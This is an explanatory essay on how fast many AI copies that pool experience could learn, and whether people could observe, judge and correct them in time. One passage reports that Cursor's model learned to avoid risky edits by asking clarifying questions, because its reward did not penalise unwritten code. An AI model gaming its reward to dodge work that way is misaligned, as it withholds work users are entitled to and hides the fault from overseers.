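# How fast AI systems that share experience could learn, and whether people could supervise them

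## What pooled learning and human oversight mean

In pooled learning, many copies of an AI system gather experience at the same time and combine what they learn. Each copy is a running instance of the system, and all the copies start from the same learned state. People cannot combine what they learn this directly. A surgeon can describe an operation to a colleague, but the colleague still has to practise it, whereas a computer can transfer everything one copy has learned to another by copying a file. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

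Human oversight means that people watch an AI system, decide whether its behaviour is acceptable, and correct it when it is not. If a system learned in an afternoon what takes a person a year, its supervisors would have one afternoon to do this.

We don't yet know how much faster than one person a pooled system could learn, what we can infer from human childhood about how much time learning requires, or whether people could watch and correct the system during a rapid early phase.

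### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Learning adjusts these weights, which start out random and become useful through a very large number of small corrections.

For a language model the correction goes like this. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a guess at the next word. A program compares the guess with the real word and expresses the error as a single number. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Finally the program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

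new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

That is one training step. The network keeps only a slight change in many weights from any single example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal instead of being shown the right answers. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use it on chatbots after the first stage of training, rewarding answers that people prefer or mathematics and code that pass a program's checks.

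In reinforcement learning, the learner produces its own data, so what it can experience depends on what it has already learned. A program that loses a video game within ten seconds never sees the second level, however often it plays. It may also need many attempts before it finds anything that earns a reward, which is why researchers run many copies at once.

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the system's state that they can test or restore later. They release one of these to the public, and after that its weights usually stay fixed, so a user who corrects a chatbot does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

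The main technical obstacle to letting models keep learning after release is catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge because the same weights store everything the network has learned. The article adds that hostile users could teach bad behaviour to a model that updated on every piece of feedback. Cost is another reason to freeze a model's weights. Freezing also makes safety work easier, because people use the same model that testers examined.

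Continual learning is learning that continues while a system is in use. The Oxford group reserves the term for changes to the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, also apply it to systems that adapt within one conversation or keep notes from one conversation to the next. Continual learning in this wider sense is already common, but systems whose weights change during use are rare. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its users' reactions to train a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. More radical methods are still at the research stage. In November 2026, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* covered a model that edited its own weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems,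 a result that nobody was known to have replicated.

### Three ways to pool

In weight sharing, copies pool what they learn by averaging the changes each would make to the weights. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a version developed at Google for mobile phones. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the network for a while on its own text or photographs, which never leave the phone, and sends back an update. The server averages the results, counting a phone with 600 examples twice as heavily as one with 300, and starts the next round from that average.

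Averaging works only if the copies have not grown too different. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and then averaged them. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did clearly better on the full collection of digits than either network alone. Networks that start from different weights can solve the same task with quite different final weights, and the average of two good sets of weights may not be good.

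Developers can partly choose how often the copies average their weights. Ordinary training of a large language model is the tightest form of weight sharing, because the chips exchange gradients at every step. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) explains that the chips therefore have to be close together and connected by very fast links. Looser methods let groups of chips train separately for a few hundred steps before averaging. The groups' weights diverge in the meantime, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the worse results at longer intervals to this divergence.

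*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that a language model trained on two machines needed about 200,000 gigabytes of traffic when the machines exchanged data at every step, 94 gigabytes at every 128th step, and 23.6 at every 512th. Exchanging 128 times less often would by itself reduce traffic only to about 1,560 gigabytes, so the lower frequency doesn't fully explain the first drop. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.1 with exchange at every step, 35.4 at every 128th, and 36.4 at every 512th. With four machines, however, exchange at every 128th step did slightly better than exchange at every step, so at this scale less frequent exchange worsened predictions only slightly and not consistently.

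Experience sharing is a form of pooling in which each copy sends its recorded experience to one central learner. Each record contains what the copy observed, what it did and what reward followed. Only the central learner adjusts the weights, and it sends the new ones back to the copies. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, Ape-X, which was built at DeepMind and trained on Atari video games. In the main experiment, 360 copies played at once, at about 50,000 frames a second in total, and sent their records to a shared store that could hold roughly two million. The learner drew most often on the records that its current weights predicted worst. Each copy fetched new weights about every 2.8 seconds.

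This arrangement tolerates delay better than weight sharing does. A gradient is correct only for the weights a copy used to calculate it, and those are out of date as soon as the learner takes another step. A record of what happened in a game after a certain move stays accurate. Horgan and colleagues concluded that the copies and the learner could even run in different data centres. They also had some copies make many random moves and others few, to give the learner a wider range of experience.

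Pooled learning requires a learning method that can use records made by older versions of the system, and not every method can. Cursor's method also shares experience, but Jackson and colleagues keep their cycle short so that the model in training is the same, or almost the same, as the model that produced the data.

In memory sharing, copies pool what they learn in a common store of notes or records that every copy can read, while their weights stay unchanged. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the basic cycle for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools. The agent looks up a relevant skill in the store, applies it, and rewrites the entry based on the result. When copies share the store, a note can help another copy as soon as the first has written it, because no training is needed first. Models with different weights can also share what they learn, and *MemCo* (2026) lists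 earlier systems that build shared knowledge across different models.

Memory sharing depends on the quality of the notes and on finding the right one. A copy can use only the notes that it retrieves and that fit into the text it can process at one time. The system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) pools experience across users. Repeated contributions compete for the few places available, so the system merges entries before adding them to the pool, and it keeps each user's personal constraints apart from the general guidance. *MemCo* adds that a lesson from one environment may be of no use in another. The survey *Empowering Real-World* (2025) reports that agents tend to repeat past experiences that resemble the current task. A bad note in a common store could therefore mislead many copies at once.

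### Wall-clock time, total experience and sample efficiency

People often mix up three quantities when they describe how fast a system learned. Wall-clock time is the time that passes for the human supervisor. Total experience is the combined experience of all the copies. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

A method can learn faster than others in clock time and still need more experience to do it. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), a method that trained in 2,048 simulated environments at once often reached strong performance in less time than two other methods, although it was less sample-efficient. The other two ran in their default configurations, so the comparison shows how typical set-ups differ, not how the methods would differ with equal amounts of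 parallel practice.

One system can train for less time than another and still use far more experience. Horgan and colleagues trained Ape-X for 5 days per game on 22.8 billion frames, while Rainbow, an earlier system that ran on a single graphics chip, trained for 10 days on 200 million. Ape-X therefore used 114 times the experience in half the wall-clock time. A speed-up is the wall-clock time one learner needs to reach a given skill, divided by the time the pooled learners need. These training times don't show that Ape-X learned twice as fast, because the two systems finished at different skill levels. The median score was 434% of the human level for Ape-X and 223% for Rainbow.

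If 1,000 copies of a system practise at the same time for 8 hours, they accumulate 8,000 hours of experience. That is about 333 days without a break, or 500 days for a person who is awake 16 hours a day. The system would not necessarily know what one learner would know after practising for those 333 days one after another.

In the extreme case, the copies pool their experience only once, at the end, so all 8,000 hours come from a copy's first day. Similarly, a thousand people on their first day at the piano would learn a great deal about beginners' mistakes, but much of what they learned would be the same, and none of them would have reached the pieces that a pianist can first attempt after six months. No copy would have observed a whole process that takes longer than 8 hours, such as the growth of a seed.

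If the copies pool what they learn every hour, the second hour builds on what all of them learned in the first, and there are eight rounds in eight hours. At Ape-X's pace of one refresh every 2.8 seconds, there would be more than 10,000. How much this helps depends on the serial fraction, the share of learning that must happen in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before. The thousand copies may also learn things the single learner would miss, since they can be in a thousand different situations on the same day.

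Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests find the pooled system as skilled after its 8 hours as a single learner after 10 days. The speed-up is 240 hours divided by 8, or 30. The pooled system has used 8,000 hours (333 days) of experience to the single learner's 240, so its sample efficiency is about 33 times worse. Someone told only about the 333 days of experience would overrate the system's skill, and the sample efficiency alone doesn't show that it reached that skill in 8 hours.

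### Observing, judging and correcting

Oversight begins with observing, which means getting information about the system's behaviour to a responsible person. In the example above, it would take 1,000 people to read the records as fast as the copies produced them, if each person could keep up with one copy. In practice, supervisors read samples and rely on automatic monitors for the rest. The detection lag is the time between a fault appearing and a responsible person learning of it. If all 1,000 copies share a fault, a lag of one hour means 1,000 hours of faulty behaviour in total.

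What a supervisor can observe depends on how the systems pool what they learn. Experience sharing collects the records in one place, and memory sharing usually leaves text that a person can read. Weight sharing, as McMahan and colleagues designed it, keeps the raw data on each phone, and they see no reason to store the updates after the server has applied them. This protects users' privacy, but it leaves a supervisor at the centre with little to inspect besides the weights.

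Judging means deciding whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. Testers can take their time with a frozen system because it doesn't change. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a system that keeps learning should ideally be tested after every change, but that this is infeasible when changes are frequent and differ from user to user. Cursor, which makes one central model, runs a set of tests on each new checkpoint before release.

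A model's behaviour can be hard to judge even when people can see it. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's model had begun asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The reward did not penalise the model for code it didn't write, so training had favoured asking. Clarifying questions are often good practice, which made the problem hard to spot, but the company's monitoring revealed it by showing that the rate of edits was falling.

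Correcting a system can mean stopping it, restoring a checkpoint or retraining it. Stopping it prevents further damage if the order reaches every copy, but the fault remains in the weights. Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault removes both the fault and everything useful the system has learned since, and someone must be able to tell when the fault began. Retraining targets the cause. Cursor's engineers, for instance, changed the reward so that the model no longer benefited from avoiding edits.

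The form of pooling also affects how easily people can remove something harmful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that people can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Experience sharing presents both problems, because deleting a bad record does not undo the weight changes that the learner has already made from it. Deleting a note from a shared memory is easier, unless a copy has already written other notes based on it.

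## Arguments about how fast pooled learners could learn

Nobody has built a pooled learner that learns new skills as broadly as a person does, so claims about how fast one could learn rest on what computers can do in principle and on comparisons with people. Some writers think AI could learn to do most of the world's work within about a year of the right breakthrough, while others expect it to learn at the pace of ordinary business, through slow and expensive mistakes.

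### Copying a finished learner

The simplest argument for speed is that people could copy a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, as they copy any other file. Sotala (2012) makes this argument in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. A human child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, and when he wrote, raising one in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years. The owner of a digital mind can copy it very quickly, without teaching the copy from scratch, and pays only for the hardware that runs the copy.

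Copying a trained system means that other systems don't have to learn the same thing again, but it doesn't shorten the original learning. If a system took ten years to learn surgery, its owner could have a thousand surgeons the day after it finished, but none before then. To shorten those ten years, copies would have to learn different things at the same time and combine what they learned.

Sotala comes closer to this with a second argument, about transferring skills. A mind that had mastered a skill could pack it into a self-contained module and give it to others. In the extreme case, a population of minds would keep nearly all its skills in a few shared modules, and each mind would learn very little for itself. Sotala limits the claim to skills that can be separated from the rest of a mind, and he notes that the advantage shrinks if minds are hard to understand and modify. A developer can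 copy a whole neural network today but can't extract only its skill at surgery. Skills that fit into written notes are easier to separate, and memory sharing relies on this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he lists unlimited duplication and, for at least some forms of AI, shared memories among the advantages of digital minds. He also distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but faster, from a collective one, which consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks that divide into parts. Pooled learning resembles the collective kind. In an example from the summary's notes, a person searching the internet for a fact would find it ten times sooner by working ten times as fast, but ten people searching at once would find it only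 a little sooner than one.

In the discussion under the summary, commenter Phil Goetz used the history of science to argue that extra minds may add almost nothing. He counted significant advances using four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much. Goetz blamed organisation, because scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. If he is right, pooled learners would avoid much of the problem, since copies can combine weights or records without having to read each other's work.

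Other commenters thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon, said the field began with a fairly simple experiment that won a Nobel Prize, but within years a publishable result required a stack of several materials that was extremely difficult to make. This explanation would apply to pooled learners too, because as they made the easy discoveries, harder ones would remain. Goetz's counts fit both explanations. They also concern discoveries, whereas a system learning an existing skill can use textbooks and watch experts.

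### What identical networks can exchange

Hinton argues that digital copies of one model can share what they learn while they are still learning, by averaging the changes to their weights. He contrasts them with hardware that works more like a brain, in which the learned knowledge depends on the quirks of one particular machine. Such a machine can pass on its knowledge only by teaching another machine to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

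In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average what they have learned. A twenty-word sentence takes up about a thousand bits as plain text, or a few hundred with good compression. Measured in bits, one exchange therefore carries as much as several billion compressed sentences.

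The number of bits sent is a poor measure of how much anyone has learned, though. In the language-model experiment described earlier, two machines could exchange about 2,100 times less data and still predict almost as well, so most of the extra bits made little difference. Two copies that had read the same book would send each other as many bits as two copies that had read different books. A few hundred bits can also be very useful to someone who already knows enough to act on them, such as a driver who hears that a bridge is closed and may change route.

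Hinton said at a conference in May 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). That is true if the others copy the weights of the model that learned, but averaging the copies' weight changes can dilute what one of them learned. For example, if one copy in 1,000 encounters a rare fact and would raise a weight by 0.01 to learn it, while the other 999 would leave that weight unchanged, the average change is 0.00001, a thousandth of what the one copy would have made. A larger step size can make up for some of this, until training becomes unstable. Sharing experience handles rare events better, because the central learner can return to a surprising record many times, as the learner in the game-playing system Ape-X did.

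Brown also reports Hinton's point that chatbots know far more than a person, although they have far fewer connections than a brain. This is good evidence that many machines can take in a huge amount of text at the same time. It is weaker evidence about how fast they could learn a new job, because the chatbots needed far more text than any person could read.

### One system in every job

Dwarkesh Patel makes a bold version of the argument in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He begins by saying that language models don't get better with practice as an employee does. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. Each student leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who reads the notes and tries to play. Patel thinks nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes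 became.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that after six months would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. Copies in different jobs could then combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

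If Patel's saxophone comparison is right, pooling experience would have to involve more than sharing memory, because the students in the example share memory by leaving notes for each other, and the notes don't transfer the skill. The copies would probably need to update their weights while they worked, or send their experience to a learner that updated its own. Few deployed systems do either.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but noted that progress might be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. He reasoned that companies already had enough computing power to make an AI vastly superhuman if it matched the best people's sample efficiency and needed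 no more computing than a brain does. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it learned that efficiently. A company that placed a copy in every job would also have to pay for the computing each copy used to learn.

In November 2025, Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence. The transcript, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, shows that the two men agreed on less than people sometimes suggest. Sutskever described the system he wants to build as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He thought current models were far from this. A real fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data these models were trained on and knows much less, but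 knows it more deeply.

Patel raised the merging of copies. He asked whether a model that learned every job at once would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in what AI can do. Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible, but he found it hard to say how rapid because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. He also expected companies to specialise. One might use a huge amount of computing and experience to become excellent at litigation, and its competitors wouldn't want to repeat the work. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would go differently.

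Sutskever also saw diminishing returns in copying researchers, because a research group needs people who think differently. This objection is weaker for copies that work in different places, because their experience will differ even if they start out thinking alike. But experience can become repetitive too. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed, and suggests that the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies. To use an invented exponent, if the error rate were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, going from a thousand copies to a million would halve it.

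Patel also passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge about how the merging might work. Specialised agents would do their jobs, and a central model would then learn from all of them in batches by distillation, which means training one network to imitate the outputs of others. Distillation can combine agents whose weights have grown too different to average, as they might after months in different jobs. However, Hinton calls this kind of teaching slow and painful, so agents that specialise would lose some of the advantage he describes. They would keep some of it, because a computer can work through far more examples in a day than a human student can.

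### Ten copies and one hour

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the writer Gwern discussed whether pooled experience could replace experience gained in sequence. In an article about how long it would take to train an AI with a brain-like learning algorithm, Byrnes had assumed that copies of the AI could not pool what they learned. He turned this assumption into a thought experiment in the comments.

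Suppose developers have a model that is like an eight-year-old's brain, and they understand how it learns but not what it has learned. They make ten copies. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the rest do other things. Could the developers then combine everything the copies learned into one model, and would that model be as good as one that had done all ten activities one after another?

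Byrnes thought someone who works in machine learning would say yes, because the field has always done this. He took this as some evidence, but not proof, because his article was about a learning algorithm substantially different from the ones in use.

Byrnes thought a biologist would say that brains can't merge, since they did not evolve to and there is no reason to expect that they could. People split up projects and teach each other what they find, but he considered this different from merging. An AI in training already has textbooks and lectures, and he didn't expect conversations between copies of the AI to add much to them.

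His own answer lay in between. Some things have to be learned in order, as people learn multiplication before exponentiation. But he was cautiously optimistic that a model could gain at least some of its experience in parallel if the copies' activities were different enough and the copies merged and split again often enough. He added a note to his article that training might be faster than the worst case it described.

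Gwern objected that the biologist's answer is circular. Animals can't split and merge or store their experience for exact replay, so they would never have learned this way even if their brains' algorithms allowed it. The fact that they don't is thus no evidence that the algorithms don't allow it. Gwern called it pure speculation to reply that there are several families of learning algorithms and evolution happened to choose one that works only in sequence. Even if that were true, Gwern added, it wouldn't show that the sequential family was better.

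Gwern also gave reasons to expect pooling to help. Any learner that adjusts itself in small steps relies on noisy estimates of which way to change, and more examples improve those estimates. A learner can also benefit from watching others. Someone facing a maze full of deadly traps, for example, would want as many people as possible to go through it first. His last example was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It searches through possible moves to produce better evaluations than its network can make alone, and repeatedly retrains the network on them. He saw no benefit in making the network ignore these evaluations and learn from one experience at a time.

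In reply, Byrnes agreed that pooling would be useful and would do no harm, but he said he didn't know how useful it would be. If a person's skills take thirty years of experience, he asked, could pooling cut that to fifteen years, or five, or two?

Gwern's objection seems right, since animals could not have merged their experience even if their learning algorithms permitted it. This removes one reason to doubt that a brain-like algorithm could merge experience, but it doesn't establish that one could merge ten hours of it without loss. The evidence for lossless merging comes from other kinds of algorithms. Gwern's maze shows why adding copies can't eliminate every sequential step. If none of a thousand runners gets past the third trap, nobody has seen the fourth, and a second group has to go in with what the first learned. His argument from noise is also limited, because further examples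 barely improve an estimate that is already good. How much these limits reduce the speed-up depends on the serial fraction, a term in Amdahl's law.

### Practice that takes real time

AlphaZero plays games that have fixed rules, run inside a computer, and end with a clear result. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable work isn't like this. He disputes the idea that AI systems in a data centre could automate AI research and soon afterwards become superintelligent at everything. He thinks a system gets good at a task only by practising it, and that most practice requires difficult contact with the real world over time.

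Reed first argues that AI companies lack the records a system would need to practise. The internet contains a lot of writing about business negotiations but almost no step-by-step records of how people conducted them. He compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the major exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other kinds of work are still in that position.

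He then considers whether better sample efficiency or simulation could solve the problem. He argues that better sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist, since a learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. Simulation is difficult for a different reason, because a system that has never done a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Even in programming, Reed reports, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that buyers reveal what they want through what they do, so the data exists only once somebody offers them a product.

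Reed admits that parts of the argument are guesswork. His argument is mainly against learning in isolation. A pooled learner with copies working throughout the economy would get the practice he says it needs, and he cites Patel's idea of an intelligence explosion through broad deployment as a version of his own view. Reed and Patel disagree more about how fast deployment could go than about whether AI could learn this way.

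The objection still applies to pooled learning when results take a long time to arrive. Suppose a copy advises a company on raising money and learns six months later whether the advice was good. A thousand copies advising a thousand companies would get a thousand results, far more than any human adviser sees in a career. But the results would all arrive after the same six months, and only then could the copies try something better. In two years they would complete four rounds of learning, however many copies there were. Work with quick results, such as writing code that a program can test, doesn't have this limit. Reed adds, crediting the researcher Herbie Bradley, that the work may change as companies adopt AI, which would make some older lessons out of date.

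Much of what people learn at work is also useful in only one place. Patel's essay of December 2025 describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was deciding from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem that a network could easily learn. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and a separate training process for every such small task wouldn't be worth building. A worker does hundreds of these tasks a day, and they change from one day to the next.

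Ten thousand copies in ten thousand laboratories would therefore each learn many things that are of no use to the others. They might still learn something general, such as which differences between laboratories to look out for, and a new copy could then adapt faster than the first ones did. Patel also expects AI workers to pick up local knowledge more easily than new employees do, because they could read a company's messages and files in minutes and take over the skills of the AI workers already there.

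### Gathering the data in months

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disputes the claim that a lack of real-world data would hold AI back for years. It accepts that today's methods need so many examples that learning every job with them could take decades. But it argues that AI systems would first become very good at AI research, inside a data centre, and would replace those methods with a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. The data for each job would then be quite easy to collect. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads, an AI would have 300 years of experience within four months.

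The multiplication is correct, since 1,000 people working for 4 months makes 4,000 months, or about 333 years. The recordings would also answer one of Reed's objections, because they would show people doing the work instead of writing about it. And they would be better than the combined first four months of a thousand beginners, since some of the people would have been in the job for decades. But four months of recordings couldn't show anyone starting a project and learning two years later that it had failed. The AI would also be watching other people's decisions, so it would still have to find out what happens when it makes its own mistakes.

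The reply depends on several assumptions, the first being that automated research would produce the efficient learning algorithm. Forethought suggests four ways this might happen: better training methods, better learning within a conversation, artificial training data, and a search for entirely new approaches. It accepts that AI systems will probably still learn inefficiently when they begin to match people at AI research, but expects their greater numbers, speed and knowledge to make up for it. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century.

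Past progress doesn't settle how fast these systems could learn. Reed thinks that much of the improvement in language models has come from better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought finds this quite plausible and is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning. It is more hopeful about combining several of the routes.

The second assumption is that an algorithm developed on computer tasks would also work on real-world jobs. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can learn both. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was designed for text and turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. These examples make the assumption reasonable, though the developers already had plenty of training data in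 the new field or could generate it. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought would test them on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and expects an algorithm that succeeds on all of these to work elsewhere.

Forethought's four-month figure also assumes that everyone cooperates to collect the data quickly. Where knowledge belongs to a single role, the AI would have to follow the one person who has it, as an apprentice does, and this would take longer. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay them enough to change their minds, or could agree to train a system that works only for the company that supplied the data. Overall, it guesses that AI would learn to automate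 most work in competitive industries within a year of the research breakthrough. Exclusive agreements would slow this down, because copies at one company could not pool what they learned with copies at another.

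## The mathematics of learning in parallel

Amdahl's law, the formula for how the serial fraction limits the speed-up, comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl considered programs in which many processors can share one part of the work while the rest has to run step by step. Sotala applies the law to digital minds, and it fits pooled learning if copies take the place of processors:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

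If a single learner needs 1 unit of time, n copies need s + (1 − s)/n, where s is the serial fraction. The serial part takes as long as it would for one learner, and the copies divide the rest equally.

### Thirty years and 10,000 copies

Suppose a single learner needs 30 years to acquire some set of skills. (The figure comes from human development, which a later section discusses.) With pooling, the wall-clock time would be:

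| Serial fraction | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 218 days | 111 days | 110 days |
| 0.1% | 120 days | 12 days | 11 days |
| 0 | 110 days | 1.1 days | almost none |

With a serial fraction of 10%, going from 100 copies to 10,000 saves only about three months. With no serial part, the same increase cuts the time from 110 days to about one. If s is the serial fraction, the speed-up can never exceed 1/s, and a system with 1/s copies reaches about half that limit.

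Nobody knows the serial fraction of general learning, and the table shows that 10,000 copies could need a day or three years depending on its value. Byrnes was in effect asking for this number when he asked whether pooling could cut thirty years of experience to fifteen, five or two. With 10,000 copies, those three times correspond to serial fractions of about 50%, 17% and 7%.

Anyone who has measured a speed-up can calculate the serial fraction, s, from it. In the invented example of 1,000 copies that learned 30 times as fast as one, s would be 3.2%. That figure would apply only to one skill, one learning method and one way of pooling, and s could be very different for another skill. Waiting for results can set a minimum for s. A single wait of six months, such as to find out whether advice on raising money was good, is 1.7% of 30 years, which alone limits the speed-up to 60. If the learner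 has to try, wait and improve six times in a row, the waits add up to three years, or 10%.

Sotala treats faster hardware as a separate advantage from adding copies, because a mind that runs twice as fast gets through the serial part in half the time too. A system could therefore beat the times in the table if each copy also read and practised faster than the single learner, although faster hardware would not shorten a six-month wait.

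Sotala also cites John Gustafson's 1988 point that, in practice, the part of a problem that processors can share grows as people add data, while the serial part stays the same. More processors may then solve a larger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. With a serial fraction of 10%, the 30 years consist of 3 years that must happen in sequence and 27 that the copies can share. Ten thousand copies get through those 27 years in about a day. If they carried on for a year instead, they would collect 10,000 years of experience and finish after four years in total. A single learner would need 10,003 years, so the speed-up would be about 2,500, compared with only 10 for the original goal. The extra experience might not be worth having, though, since much of it could be repetitive, as Patel expects of the millionth AI consultant.

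### What shared data saves

Amdahl's law holds for learning only if an hour of one copy's experience contributes as much to learning as an hour of the single learner's. Mathematicians have worked out when this is true for simple forms of reinforcement learning.

They usually measure a learner by its regret, the reward it loses because it is still learning. Agarwal, Ganguly and Aggarwal (2021), in *Communication Efficient Parallel Reinforcement Learning*, define regret for M agents that each run for T steps:

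regret = M × T × (best possible average reward per step) − (total reward of all the agents)

A learner has to estimate which actions give the highest reward, and the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. Suppose, as a simplification, that a lone agent loses 1/√t of a point at step t because of its remaining errors. Its total loss after T steps, called its regret, is then about 2√T. If M agents learn in isolation, their total regret is about 2M√T.

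If the agents share all their data, they have M × t observations by step t, and each agent loses only 1/√(Mt) at that step. Over M agents and T steps, the total regret is about 2√(MT), which is smaller than the isolated agents' total by a factor of √M.

The saving in time is larger than this. Dividing the regret by the M × T steps that the agents take gives an average loss per step of 2/√T in isolation and 2/√(MT) with sharing. To bring the average loss down to L, an isolated agent needs T = 4/L² steps, while agents that share need T = 4/(M × L²) steps each, so they get there M times sooner. For an average loss of 0.02, an isolated agent needs 10,000 steps, while 100 agents that share need 100 steps each. The total experience is 10,000 steps in both cases, so pooling wastes none of it, and the serial fraction in Amdahl's law is zero.

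Agarwal and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a real algorithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its total regret is at most of order D × S × √(M × A × T), where S is the number of states (situations an agent can be in) and A is the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps an agent taking the best route needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Earlier work on single agents implies that no algorithm could guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √(M × T).

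The proof assumes that each agent has its own copy of the same environment, unaffected by the other agents. Copies of a program that play the same video game meet this condition. Patel's AI workers in ten thousand laboratories would not, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently. If a method works 5 percentage points worse in one laboratory than on average, data from more laboratories will make the estimate of the average more precise but will not reduce the 5-point gap.

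The diameter must also be finite, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out environments with irreversible mistakes, such as Gwern's maze of deadly traps. The M-fold saving can't continue indefinitely as the number of agents grows, because an agent that starts 40 steps from a reward needs at least 40 steps to reach it, even if a million others start at the same time.

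### What limited communication costs

So far the agents have shared every observation immediately. Agarwal and colleagues show that they can communicate much less often without increasing the order of the regret. Each agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and what followed. When one agent's new trials of an action in a given state reach 1/M of the total recorded for that action and state at the last exchange, all the agents send their counts to a server. The server adds them up, finds the most favourable environment consistent with the data, and sends every agent the best behaviour for that environment. This optimism makes the agents try actions they know little about.

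Under this rule, exchanges are frequent at the start, when the counts are small, and then become rarer. Each exchange happens only after at least one count has grown by a factor of about 1 + 1/M, and a count that keeps growing by a fixed factor becomes very large after few exchanges. The number of exchanges is therefore at most of order M × S × A × log(MT). Doubling the length of the run raises this limit by a fixed amount, however long the run is.

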